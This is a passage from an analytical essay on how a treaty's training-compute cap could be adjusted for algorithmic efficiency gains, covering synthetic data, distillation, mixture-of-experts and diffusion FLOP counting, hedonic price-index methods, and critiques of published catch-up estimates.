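Erben and colleagues' exclusion doesn't cover data that a model generates for its own training as it learns. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10^11 to train on the result. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the system's current skill. A developer could keep the compute used to generate data from counting by having a finished model produce a reusable data set instead, but the data would be less well matched to what the new model still had to learn.

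Synthetic data doesn't fully replace human data either. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often gives worse results than a mix that includes some human-written material. Developers under a cap would probably need more of both.

### Distillation from existing models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and needed only 3 per cent of the computation used to train BERT. That is about 33 times less computation, but for lower performance, and the last 3 per cent of capability might have taken much more. BERT also had to be trained first, and a cap on each model would not count that computation towards DistilBERT's total.

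Developers have more recently combined distillation with other methods, which makes its contribution harder to isolate. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how far synthetic data can extend these savings. It also notes that some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, developers collected answers from a pool of other models and had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade them. This stage raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues estimate that the part of the stage they would count took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Their count leaves out the computation used to generate the other models' answers and grades.

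Under their proposal, whether the teacher's computation counts depends on the form of its output. It counts if the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. A teacher ten times the student's size then adds 20 operations per student parameter for each token to the six needed to train the student, which leaves less than a quarter of the cap for the student's own training. If the teacher instead writes ordinary text in advance, the text is reusable and the student can use the whole cap. A student usually learns more per token from probabilities, but a strict cap could make text the better choice.

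Suitable teachers would remain available under MIRI's draft, because people could keep using models trained before the treaty. MIRI gives the training computation of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If DistilBERT's ratio of 3 per cent applied, a student could come close to that model with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth of the cap. That ratio comes from a much older and smaller model, so it isn't a reliable guide, but even a much smaller saving would matter. Distillation is also an established technique, so a ban on new algorithms wouldn't stop it. Its main limit is the teacher, because a student trained to copy a model's outputs is unlikely to get far beyond that model. If the coalition stops anyone from training stronger teachers, this source of substitution should eventually run out.

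### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation on each answer, either by having the model reason in more steps or by generating many answers and selecting the best. Training models to reason has made this more worthwhile. Erben and colleagues leave the computation used to produce answers outside a threshold for developers because it takes place after release, often under someone else's control. They would count it only when it is part of training.

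The amount of computation this substitution takes depends on how many answers people need. The Chinchilla rule gives a training run of 10^24 FLOP about 41 billion parameters, so the finished model uses about 8.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A company whose users generate 12 trillion tokens uses about as much computation on answers as it did on training, and making every answer ten times longer would raise that to about ten times the training computation. But someone with one dangerous question could have the model generate a billion tokens with 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used in training.

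That second user is the one who matters for a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, so when the regulator tests whether a model reaches y\*, it should allow much more thinking time than ordinary customers would pay for. It should allow the base-year models the same amount, or it would mistake the extra thinking time for a gain in training efficiency.

### Counting more, capping more or correcting the index

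The first remedy is to widen the definition of training computation. Counting synthetic data generation and all use of teacher models would remove some of the easiest substitutes. Hardware records cover everything that runs on a developer's own chips, but they don't show what each computation was for, and they miss work done by another company's model over the internet. UltraFeedback, a public data set for post-training, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their computation. Erben and colleagues note that auditors can't easily tell whether a data set contains synthetic text or which model produced it.

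If each student had to count all of its teacher's training compute, every student of gpt-oss-120B would break a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because the teacher itself took 5 × 10^24. If the regulator instead divided that compute among the students, each one's share would shrink towards zero as their number grew. The regulator would also have to recount base-year runs under the wider definition, because otherwise the change in definition would look like a fall in efficiency.

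A second approach is to cap several inputs. MIRI's post-training limit caps one of them, and MIRI expects its research restrictions to somewhat limit improvements in data quality. Each additional cap needs its own unit, inspectors and adjustments. Generated tokens can be counted in principle, but a thousand tokens from a strong teacher model may improve a model more than a million from a weak one. Expert-made data has no obvious unit other than money.

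A single cap on all inputs could also be set in money, the unit a cost-of-living index uses. Developers would then gain no room under the cap by moving spending from FLOP to data. Erben and colleagues consider such a threshold feasible but harder to run, because nobody has settled whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and estimates of training cost are very uncertain. A spending cap would also have to follow the price of computation, which they say falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At a 3x annual efficiency gain, the part of the cap that covers computation would have to fall about 16-fold in two years, compared with ninefold for the efficiency gain alone.

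The third remedy keeps the simple FLOP count and corrects the index. A regulator could survey developers' use of uncounted inputs and apply a formula, but the result depends heavily on the elasticity. In the earlier table, the correction for the same tenfold rise in X ranges from none to 186x. The superlative formulas that solve the problem for consumer prices don't help here. They infer how much each good matters from what people spend on it, and a binding cap makes spending an unreliable measure because developers can't buy as much FLOP as they want. In the example, X rises from 30 to 92 per cent of spending, although its exponent in the formula is still 0.3.

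Trial runs would remove the need to estimate an elasticity. The regulator would train models at and below the cap to find the smallest run that still reached y\*. It would use the best data it could obtain, existing models as teachers and a generous limit on thinking time. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the regulator could afford several runs a year, though runs near the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost much more. The trials should begin before the cap takes effect, because the first adjustment would otherwise rely entirely on measurements from a time when FLOP was plentiful.

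Trial runs combined with a separate limit on post-training seem the best of these options, since neither requires tracing the computation behind every data set. Data would be the largest expense. A regulator that used only public data sets would miss the effect of companies' private, expert-made data, and its cap would still be too loose. To find out by how much, it would have to commission similar data or require companies to lend theirs for the trials.

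## Hedonic adjustment for new architectures

A regulator can use trial runs to compare model designs only if it can train them to similar levels of performance. This isn't always possible with a new design, because the old one may be too expensive to train at the scale that matters or may never match the new one's performance. Statistical offices have a similar problem when a new product has no counterpart among those sold the year before. One of their solutions is hedonic adjustment, which uses regression to estimate the value of a product's characteristics.

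### When there is nothing to match

The traditional way to hold quality constant is to price the same model at both dates. In *The Expanding Role of Hedonic Methods in the Official Statistics* (2001), Brent Moulton of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis explains that this method has problems when new models appear or old ones disappear. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, an overview by the BLS, gives an example. A manufacturer doubles a computer's memory from 32 to 64 megabytes and keeps the price at $1,500. If the BLS treated the two machines as the same product, it would record no price change. But its regression values the extra memory at $53.95, so it records a fall of 3.6 per cent.

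A hedonic regression explains price by characteristics. In the time-dummy form, one equation covers both years:

ln p = a + b × ln s + d × D + u

Here p is the price, s is a characteristic such as speed, D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second, and u is what the equation leaves unexplained. The price index is e^d. The four computers below are hypothetical, and no model is on sale in both years.

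| Computer | Year | Speed | Price (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| C | 1 | 225 | 1,200 |
| D | 1 | 900 | 2,400 |

The average price rises by 20 per cent. But in both years price is proportional to the square root of speed, so b is 0.5, and e^d is 0.8, which means that a computer of any given speed has become 20 per cent cheaper.

The imputation form fits a separate equation to each year and uses these equations to fill in missing prices. The year-0 equation predicts that computer D would have cost 100 × √900, or 3,000 euros. It actually costs 2,400 euros, so the index is again 0.8. The two forms agree because b is the same in both years. If fast computers had fallen in price more than slow ones, imputation would give a different index for each speed, while the time-dummy form would give one average.

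### From cars to computers

Andrew Court introduced the name "hedonic" in a 1939 study of car prices published by General Motors. He thought his indexes measured what a car contributed to its buyer's happiness. Zvi Griliches revived the method in 1961 in a paper for a US review of price statistics. Official statisticians were slow to follow, as Triplett (1991) describes in *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*. The Census Bureau began using a hedonic index for new houses in 1968, but the next official use in the United States came only in December 1985, when the BEA adopted price indexes for computer equipment that it had developed with IBM. These indexes used the imputation form to estimate prices for computers on sale in only one of the two periods being compared.

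Before 1985 the BEA had no acceptable price index for computers, so it used one that was fixed at 1. According to Moulton, its later index falls by an average of 17.5 per cent a year from 1959 to 2000. That is a total fall by a factor of about 2,700, whereas the fixed index would have shown no change. Hedonic adjustment had much smaller effects on the indexes for other products. It lowered the measured price change for televisions by only 0.1 percentage points a year, and it raised the index for rents because it allowed for the ageing of buildings.

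The most basic objection is that a regression can't adjust for a characteristic it omits. Early studies of cars used weight as a stand-in for equipment and comfort, although buyers don't want weight for its own sake. Starting with the 1977 models, American manufacturers made some cars smaller outside but at least as roomy inside. A regression on weight would have treated this change as a loss of quality.

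The coefficients can also be unstable. Triplett reports cases in which one researcher got widely different indexes from the same data and method. Characteristics often change together, so their effects are hard to separate, and in computing they change quickly. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* describes a compromise between pooling many years, which gives a larger sample, and comparing only neighbouring periods, in which the products are more alike.

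Critics also objected that analysts have too much freedom in choosing the variables. Triplett accepts that many studies were poor but points out that the traditional method involves judgement too. BLS staff once decided that replacing a car's analogue clock with a digital one was only a change of style, not an improvement in quality. Triplett predicts that separate teams given the same cases would sometimes reach different answers.

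Better matching can reduce the need for regression. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* finds that hedonic indexes for personal computers fell sharply while matched indexes hardly moved, because the models that disappear tend to be losing value. But Moulton cites Federal Reserve researchers who matched computers every month, weighted them by current sales and captured the full improvement in quality without a regression.

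### The regression behind the efficiency estimates

For training, FLOP take the place of price, and performance takes the place of quality. A regression with architecture features could be written as

y = a + k × ln C + g × x + d × t + u

where y is performance, C is training FLOP, x is a feature of the architecture and t is the date in years. At equal performance, one year of progress reduces the FLOP needed by a factor of e^(d/k), and one unit of the feature reduces them by e^(g/k).

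Without x, this time-dummy regression is the usual way to estimate algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu define effective compute for image classifiers as a constant plus 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for each unit of ln C. The ratio of these coefficients is 1.03, so the yearly gain is e^1.03, or 2.8x. At that rate, the computation needed halves every eight months, close to their published estimate of nine months. The language-model regression by Ho and colleagues has the same form, with one date term for parameters and another for data.

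These estimates therefore have the same omitted-variable problem as any time-dummy index. The date coefficient includes the effect of everything that changed over the period and that the equation omits, such as better data, more careful tuning or test questions that leaked into the training data. An omitted feature that is more common in large runs also distorts k, which is Whitfill's objection in hedonic terms.

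Adding architecture features removes some of this bias but creates a new risk. A computer's speed belongs in a price regression because buyers want speed. An architecture is only a means of reaching a given performance, and a better one is part of the progress that the cap has to offset. Suppose the only advance in two years is a design that cuts the FLOP needed sevenfold, and that half of all new models use it, regardless of size.

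| What the regulator uses as the index | E | Cap, starting from 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Date effect, with the design left out of the regression | 2.6 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Date effect, with the design included | 1 | 10^24 |
| Date and design effects together | 7 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Only the last row gives the minimum FLOP needed to match the old performance. If the regulator leaves out the design, it measures the average developer, and if it includes the design but looks only at the date effect, it misses the advance altogether.

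The imputation form corresponds to the scaling experiments. Researchers fit a curve to the old design's results, estimate how much computation it would need to match the new design, and divide by the computation the new design used, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs. A regulator that can afford to train both designs can compare them directly. It needs a regression only for larger scales or for models it knows solely from published descriptions.

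### Counting parameters in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include all of its small networks, called experts, while its active parameters include only those that a given token uses. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that neither number reliably predicts performance. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Ling-mini-beta reached a lower loss and did slightly better on tasks. The table applies the formula 6 × N × D to both models.

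| Model and parameter count | FLOP | Apparent gain over the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1x |
| Mixture-of-experts, active parameters | 5.1 × 10^21 | 7.2x |
| Mixture-of-experts, total parameters | 1.05 × 10^23 | 0.35x |

Active parameters give the right FLOP count, because an expert that a token doesn't use performs no arithmetic for it. If the 7.2x gain held at the cap, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 1.4 × 10^23. A regulator that counted total parameters would think the new design needed almost three times as much computation and would leave the cap unchanged. Total parameters still belong in the regression as a feature, because the unused experts add capacity. Those experts also take up memory, which a FLOP cap doesn't count.

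The 7.2x figure compares models trained on the same amount of data, not the least computation each architecture needs to reach the same loss. The dense model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the common rule of thumb of 20, so a larger dense model trained on less text could probably have matched its loss with less computation. A different mixture-of-experts model might also have needed less, so 7.2x could be too high or too low.

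A yes-or-no variable for mixture-of-experts would be as crude as weight in a hedonic regression for cars. Tian and colleagues conclude from experiments with more than 300 models that the efficiency gain rises as the share of active experts falls and as training computation grows, and also depends on the size of each expert. The regression would need a variable for each of these factors and a term that lets the gain vary with ln C. It would also need data from well-tuned models, because mixture-of-experts designs work best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense ones.

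A gain that grows with computation conflicts with the constant 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants, not its exponents, which would make the gain roughly the same at every scale. The difference between 2x and 7x may partly reflect real changes in design, since the same name is used for both figures.

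### Scoring diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills in several at a time, so it can produce text faster. Developers have regarded such models as inefficient to train, because a widely cited study found that they needed 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

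Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* and found that part of the compute gap comes from how researchers measure loss. Earlier studies scored diffusion models as if they revealed tokens in random order, which gives only an upper bound on the loss. Scored that way, masked diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much computation as autoregressive models at 10^20 FLOP. The ratio fell to 12.8 when the same models were scored in the order in which they generate tokens. The choice of scoring method alone would therefore change a hedonic coefficient for diffusion by a factor of 1.4. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports ratios of 14 to 27 for several diffusion designs, all based on upper bounds.

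Design changes reduced the gap further. Filling in text in blocks of 32 tokens lowered the ratio to 9.6, and splitting the network into one part that reads and another that fills in the text lowered it to 7.8. With blocks of four tokens, the ratio was 3.0. A coefficient estimated from last year's diffusion models could be several times too large for this year's.

A less efficient design doesn't change the correct cap, because F_t(y\*) depends only on the most efficient recipe. But it can distort a regression estimate of the index. Suppose the correct index is 9 and a fifth of the latest models are diffusion models that need 12.8 times as much computation. If the regression has no variable for diffusion, the average model will look less efficient by a factor of 12.8^0.2, or 1.7. The index will then be 5.4 instead of 9, and the cap will be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^23. Developers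 may have chosen diffusion because their customers value its speed, which the cap doesn't take into account.

Diffusion could also become the more efficient design at larger scales. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests this for a variant that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. For masked diffusion, the curves Wang and colleagues fitted fall slightly faster than the autoregressive curve, but they would not cross it until about 10^37 FLOP, far beyond any cap under discussion.

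New designs can make the FLOP count itself unreliable. Wang and colleagues reject the 6 × N × D formula for their comparison because it omits the step that compares tokens with one another, and that step's share of the computation differs between designs. One kind of block diffusion processes two copies of every text during training, one intact and one partly hidden, which roughly doubles the computation. A developer who counted only the original text could report 10^24 FLOP for a run that used about 2 × 10^24.

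### Operations with fewer bits

Storing numbers with fewer bits makes each operation faster but less precise. An H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if 16 chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits, they would need about one year at 8 bits. A cap that counts every operation equally treats the two runs as the same size, although the 8-bit run costs about half as much and may produce a slightly worse model.

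Precision can enter the regression as a characteristic. If the equation includes a term h × ln(bits / 16), an operation with P bits is worth

(P / 16)^(h / k)

operations with 16 bits. If h / k were 0.15, an 8-bit operation would be worth 0.90. An industry-wide move to 8 bits would then make training look 10 per cent less efficient per FLOP, even while it became much cheaper. Under a binding cap, developers would have a reason to switch back to 16 bits, because the extra precision would not count against the limit. The regulator should therefore measure F_t(y\*) at whatever precision needs the fewest operations.

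The law could instead count an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP. If 8-bit training worked just as well, the least count that reached y\* would fall by half, the index would be 2 and the cap would fall to 5 × 10^23. That cap would still allow 10^24 operations at 8 bits, as many as a cap of 10^24 that counted all operations equally. Either convention works if the regulator also applies it to the base year. The law should also cover integer arithmetic, which is not strictly floating-point but can do much of the same work.

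### When the old design can't reach the new level

An efficiency gain is the ratio of the computation two designs need to reach the same loss, so both amounts must be finite. Suppose the old design's loss can never fall below 2.0, and its distance from that floor shrinks as C^(−0.1), where C is the computation used. If the old design reaches 2.1 with 10^24 FLOP, it needs 1,024 times as much to reach 2.05 and 10 billion times as much to reach 2.01. No finite amount gets it to 2.0, so a new design that reaches 2.0 has no defined efficiency gain over it at that loss.

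*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) estimates that even at infinite scale, the loss of its diffusion models would level off at 2.41, above the floor for autoregressive models. But it attributes the difference to the gap between the true loss and the upper bound used to measure it, so computing the loss exactly might remove some or all of the difference.

Many published estimates rule out an undefined gain by assumption. Wang and colleagues fit curves with no floor, so every design eventually reaches every positive loss. Ho and colleagues left the floor out of most of their equations because their data could not determine it. Gundlach and colleagues gave LSTMs and transformers the same floor of 1.9. A finite gain from any of these equations therefore isn't evidence that the old design could have reached the new level.

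Price statisticians call this the new-goods problem. A product that didn't exist last year has no earlier price, and the IMF warns that leaving new products out can bias an index. In 1940, the economist John Hicks proposed using the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product, as the missing earlier price. The fall from that price to the actual one measures what buyers gained from the new product.

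In the 1990s, Jerry Hausman applied the idea to the breakfast cereal Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. He estimated from supermarket sales that its reservation price was about twice its actual price, and that ignoring new brands might make the official price index for cereal about 25 per cent too high. Timothy Bresnahan challenged the estimate. Hausman had assumed that prices in different cities moved together because costs changed, but a national advertising campaign could also raise prices everywhere by raising demand. The estimated reservation price also depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve at very high prices, where there are no sales to observe.

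Neither method carries over well to training. The closest counterpart to a reservation price would be the most computation a base-year developer would have used before giving up. That amount depends on budgets, so the efficiency index would rise when investors provided more money. Hausman's approach would require extending the old design's scaling curve far beyond the data, and where the curve approaches a floor, a small error could make the estimate infinite.

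A lower bound is more useful, and it requires no demand curve or assumed floor. If the best base-year recipe failed to reach some level with 10^26 FLOP, and a new design reaches it with 10^24, the gain at that level is more than 100x. But the bound may not hold at y\*, so the regulator should not divide the cap by 100. The base-year recipe reached y\* with K_0 FLOP by definition, so the regulator only has to find the least computation with which the new design reaches it.

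## Whose efficiency the index should track

The minimum computation needed to reach y\* depends on who is training the model. If one developer needs 5 × 10^22 FLOP and another needs 5 × 10^23, no single cap can hold both to the same performance, so the regulator must decide whose requirement the index measures. Statistical offices make a similar choice about households, because people who buy different things experience different rates of inflation.

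### Which households a price index represents

Suppose a rich household spends 90 euros a week and its prices rise by 2 per cent, while a poor household spends 10 euros and its prices rise by 10 per cent. The cost of the two baskets together rises by 2.8 per cent, but the average of the two inflation rates is 6 per cent. In the late 1950s, the economist S. J. Prais showed that official indices are calculated like the 2.8 per cent figure, because they weight each household by its spending. Economists call such an index plutocratic, and they call an index democratic if it gives every household the same weight. *Alternative Price Indices* (2000), an article in a journal of the BLS, describes the two types as equally valid in economic theory.

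In *Whose Inflation?*, Ley (2005) cites an estimate that the US index weights for 1990 best fitted a household at the 75th percentile of spending. He shows that a plutocratic index, which weights households by their spending, differs from a democratic index, which weights them equally, only if households spend unequal amounts, richer households buy different things, and the prices of those things move differently. The gap can also change direction. In Spain, plutocratic inflation was 0.08 percentage points below democratic inflation in 1994 and 0.13 points above it in 1997.

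An office can instead publish an index for each group. The United States has one official index for all urban consumers and another for wage earners and clerical workers, who made up about 29 per cent of the population (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2012). The government uses the wage earners' index to adjust Social Security benefits, although the elderly spend relatively more on health care (Cashell, 2010, *A Separate Consumer Price Index for the Elderly?*). In 1987, Congress told the BLS to calculate an index for the elderly as well (Stewart, 2008). According to the bureau's *The Experimental Consumer Price Index for Older Americans (CPI-E)*, the index for the elderly rose by 142.8 per cent from December 1982 to December 2011, while the two official indices rose by 131.2 and 126.7 per cent.

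The index for the elderly is less accurate than its name suggests. The BLS weights it to match older households' budgets but uses the same shops, items and prices as for everyone else. Its sample of older households is also small. According to the BLS's *R-CPI-E Homepage*, other agencies have considered the index for official uses but haven't adopted it because of these limitations. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) attributes the problem to the BLS collecting spending data from households and price data from shops, so nobody can tell which prices the elderly actually pay.

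### Four possible indices for a cap

Let F_i,t(y\*) be the FLOP that developer i needs in year t to reach y\*. A regulator could base the index on:

- the best practice known anywhere, which is the smallest F_i,t(y\*) of any developer, including those with secret recipes
- the best published practice, which is the smallest requirement of any recipe that outsiders can reproduce
- typical practice, such as the median developer's requirement
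- each developer's own requirement, which gives every developer a separate cap

In a hypothetical example, five developers each need 10^24 FLOP in the base year. Two years later, their efficiency has improved by 20x, 10x, 5x, 4x and 2x. The leader keeps its recipe secret, and the developer with the 10x gain publishes its own. The last two columns give the base-year computation equivalent to each developer's run at the cap, assuming gains are the same at every scale. The intended figure is 10^24 FLOP.

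| Index based on | E | Cap (FLOP) | Most efficient developer | Least efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice anywhere | 20 | 5 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Best published practice | 10 | 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Median developer | 5 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Separate indices | 20 to 2 | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The caps differ because the developers were equally efficient in the base year and then improved at different rates. If a developer had needed twice as much computation as the leader in the base year and still did, both would have gained equally, and an index based on either would give the same cap. The choice of developer therefore affects the cap only if the gap between them grows or shrinks. The regulator also has to use the same group at both dates. Comparing the best private recipe of the base year with today's best published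 one would understate progress, even if the gap between private and published recipes had never changed.

"Typical" can also mean an average, which again raises Prais's question about weights. If the leader in the example uses 60 per cent of all training computation and the others use 10 per cent each, a geometric mean weighted by computation gives a gain of 11x, and the cap would be 9.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting developers equally gives a gain of 6x, and the cap would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

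### How much developers differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives two estimates that bear on the size of the gap. The first is 6x a year for the most capable models, and the second is about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x, for the models estimated to have the best recipes. A model with an ordinary recipe can be among the most capable if its developer used a lot of computation.

If both rates continued, the best recipes would gain a further factor of 1.5 each year over those of the most capable models. But the evidence for this is weak, because the ranges overlap almost completely and the difference depends on which model family the study used to estimate the effect of more computation. With LLaMA 2 both rates are 4x, and with LLaMA 3.1 they are 20x and 30x. Neither rate describes a typical developer, since one tracks the best recipes and the other tracks the most capable models.

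Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with large computing budgets have gained far more from the same inventions than developers with small budgets. They estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who kept pace with the largest runs, while progress for small developers was closer to the pace of hardware improvement. This difference follows from their finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so it depends on the same long extrapolation from small experiments.

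Such a difference should largely disappear among developers who train at the cap, because their runs are all the same size. A small company and a large one that use the same recipe with 10^23 FLOP get the same benefit from it. If the regulator averaged the gains that companies had achieved at their own scales, weighted by computation, the biggest runs would dominate the index. If those runs' gains exceeded the gain at y\*, the cap would be too tight for everyone.

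Other advantages would remain under a cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that expert-made data improves training efficiency only for the companies that have it. A rival can't copy that advantage by reading a paper, the way it could copy a new optimizer.

The delay before outsiders can reproduce a private recipe also matters. Suppose the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year and the best published recipe is m months behind the best private one. The published recipe then needs

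g^(m / 12)

times as much computation. A six-month delay is worth a factor of 2.4 if efficiency improves 6x a year and 7.7 if it improves 60x. The time an open model takes to match a closed model's scores is only a rough guide to m. An open model's developer may have fallen behind because it bought less computation, or caught up because it bought more. Releasing a model's parameters also doesn't reveal the data and settings that produced them.

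### Reaching a new level and reaching an old one

Estimates of efficiency also differ because some measure how much computation better methods save in reaching a level that nobody had reached before, while others measure the savings in reaching a level that somebody has already reached, which MIRI calls catch-up progress. In the index's notation, both are values of E_t(y), taken at different levels of y.

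For a new level, y is today's best performance, and F_0(y) is the computation that base-year methods would have needed to reach it. Nobody trained that model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. For an old level, y is a performance that a real model reached in the base year, so both amounts of computation are observable in principle. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold.

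The two values are equal if better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every capability level, as the central Rosetta estimate assumes. But either value could be larger. Methods that work best at large scale save more in reaching new levels, while distillation and synthetic data, which draw on existing models, save more in reaching old ones. MIRI adds that once one developer reaches a level, others know it is attainable and may learn how to reach it.

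A cap on a fixed capability level y\* should use the catch-up figure, because somebody could, by definition, already reach y\* in the base year. The saving at today's frontier may help forecast new capabilities, but dividing K_0 by it would not hold the capability level constant.

### Where the 60x estimate comes from

MIRI's December 2025 estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for training computation with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth score from 5 to 65, MIRI looks for models that reached the score with less computation than any earlier model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their computation over time. The slope of the line is the yearly rate of catch-up at that score.

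The slopes vary widely by score. At a score of 45, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. At a score of 50, it fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, but that slope rests on only two models, released five weeks apart. The median of the twelve slopes is 16x. The 60x figure (57x before rounding) is a weighted geometric mean of the slopes. The author chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above. Leaving out the score of 45 as well would cut the mean from 57x to about 25x.

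A comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models suggests that rapid catch-up does happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better in its reasoning mode and used about a tenth of the computation. At that rate, the saving would compound to about 40x over a year. But this is one pair of models from one company, and the newer model had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

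A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both and got a weighted average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result, but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so widely. Later models may also have been tuned more towards the benchmarks or trained on more of their questions.

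The objection about inefficient models still matters for a cap, even though removing two of them changed little. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated computation, and MIRI accepts that algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week. F_0(y\*) in the recalibrated cap has to be the least computation anyone needed in the base year, not the amount used by the first developer to reach that level.

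Missing data can inflate the starting point too. GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but it isn't in the data because there is no estimate of its computation. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts with a model far larger than the task required. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, perhaps with less computation, but it also lacks an estimate.

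Errors in the computation figures tend to exaggerate progress as well. Since the method selects the smallest run, an underestimate can set a false record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis produced a rate of 200x because a couple of models had incorrect figures. With only the most reliable estimates, the weighted average is 47x and the median is 13x.

The table applies the main estimates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

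| Estimate | Gain per year | E after two years | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 6x | 36 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| Best recipes | 9x | 81 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| Catch-up, median | 16x | 256 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours |

At either catch-up rate, the recalibrated cap would fall below 10^22 FLOP within two years. MIRI proposes to start monitoring at that level, so the monitoring threshold would have to fall too.

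Taking other evidence into account, the author estimates 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x. After two years, that interval covers caps from 2.5 × 10^19 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The author and the commenter disagreed by less than this range suggests. Both forecast the computation needed by 29 September 2026 to match a model trained a year earlier with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter's was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a saving of about 13x. The commenter added that such a forecast would overstate true algorithmic progress.

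Between 2023 and 2025, developers could learn from ever stronger models. A binding cap could end the supply of such models and so slow catch-up. The size of this effect is unclear, because including distilled models in the Rosetta analysis barely changed its result (about 5x a year with them included). These historical rates are therefore more useful for deciding how soon to repeat trial runs than for setting the cap directly.

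### Choosing whose efficiency to follow

Tracking typical practice is fair because most developers could train a model close to the intended level, and no company's secret methods would decide what everyone else may do. One mistaken estimate is also unlikely to distort a median much, unlike the record-setting runs in the catch-up analysis. But in the example, an index based on typical practice gives the leader four times the intended effective compute, and the leader is the developer most likely to build something dangerous.

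The median also changes when developers enter or leave the group. If two more developers with gains of 2x joined the five in the example, the median gain would fall from 5x to 4x and the cap would rise from 2 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, although no developer had become less efficient. The regulator would need rules about who counts as a developer, much as statistical offices need rules about which households an index covers.

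Separate indices are the most accurate option if the regulator can measure each developer's efficiency accurately, and they avoid punishing a university for a company's discoveries. But they require far more data, including access to each developer's recipe and private training data. Without this access, a regulator could estimate each developer's gain from a list of the methods it uses and published figures for each method. That estimate would have the same weakness as the index for the elderly, which has its own weights but uses the same prices as the general index.

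Separate caps also reward inefficiency and give developers a reason to hide improvements. They are dangerous if an inefficient developer gets a better recipe. In the example, the least efficient developer is allowed 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it hired the leader's engineers or stole the leader's recipe, it could match a base-year run of 10^25 FLOP before the regulator adjusted its cap.

The definition of F_t(y\*) requires the index to track best practice anywhere, since a level stays out of reach only if no known recipe can reach it under the cap. Best practice is therefore the natural choice for a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, but it makes the cap tighter than intended for every developer except the leader. The least efficient developer in the example would be limited to the equivalent of 10^23 base-year FLOP, a tenth of the intended level. MIRI wants the threshold to allow the most advanced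 AI that doesn't substantially increase catastrophic risk, so this loss counts against a tight cap even by MIRI's own standard.

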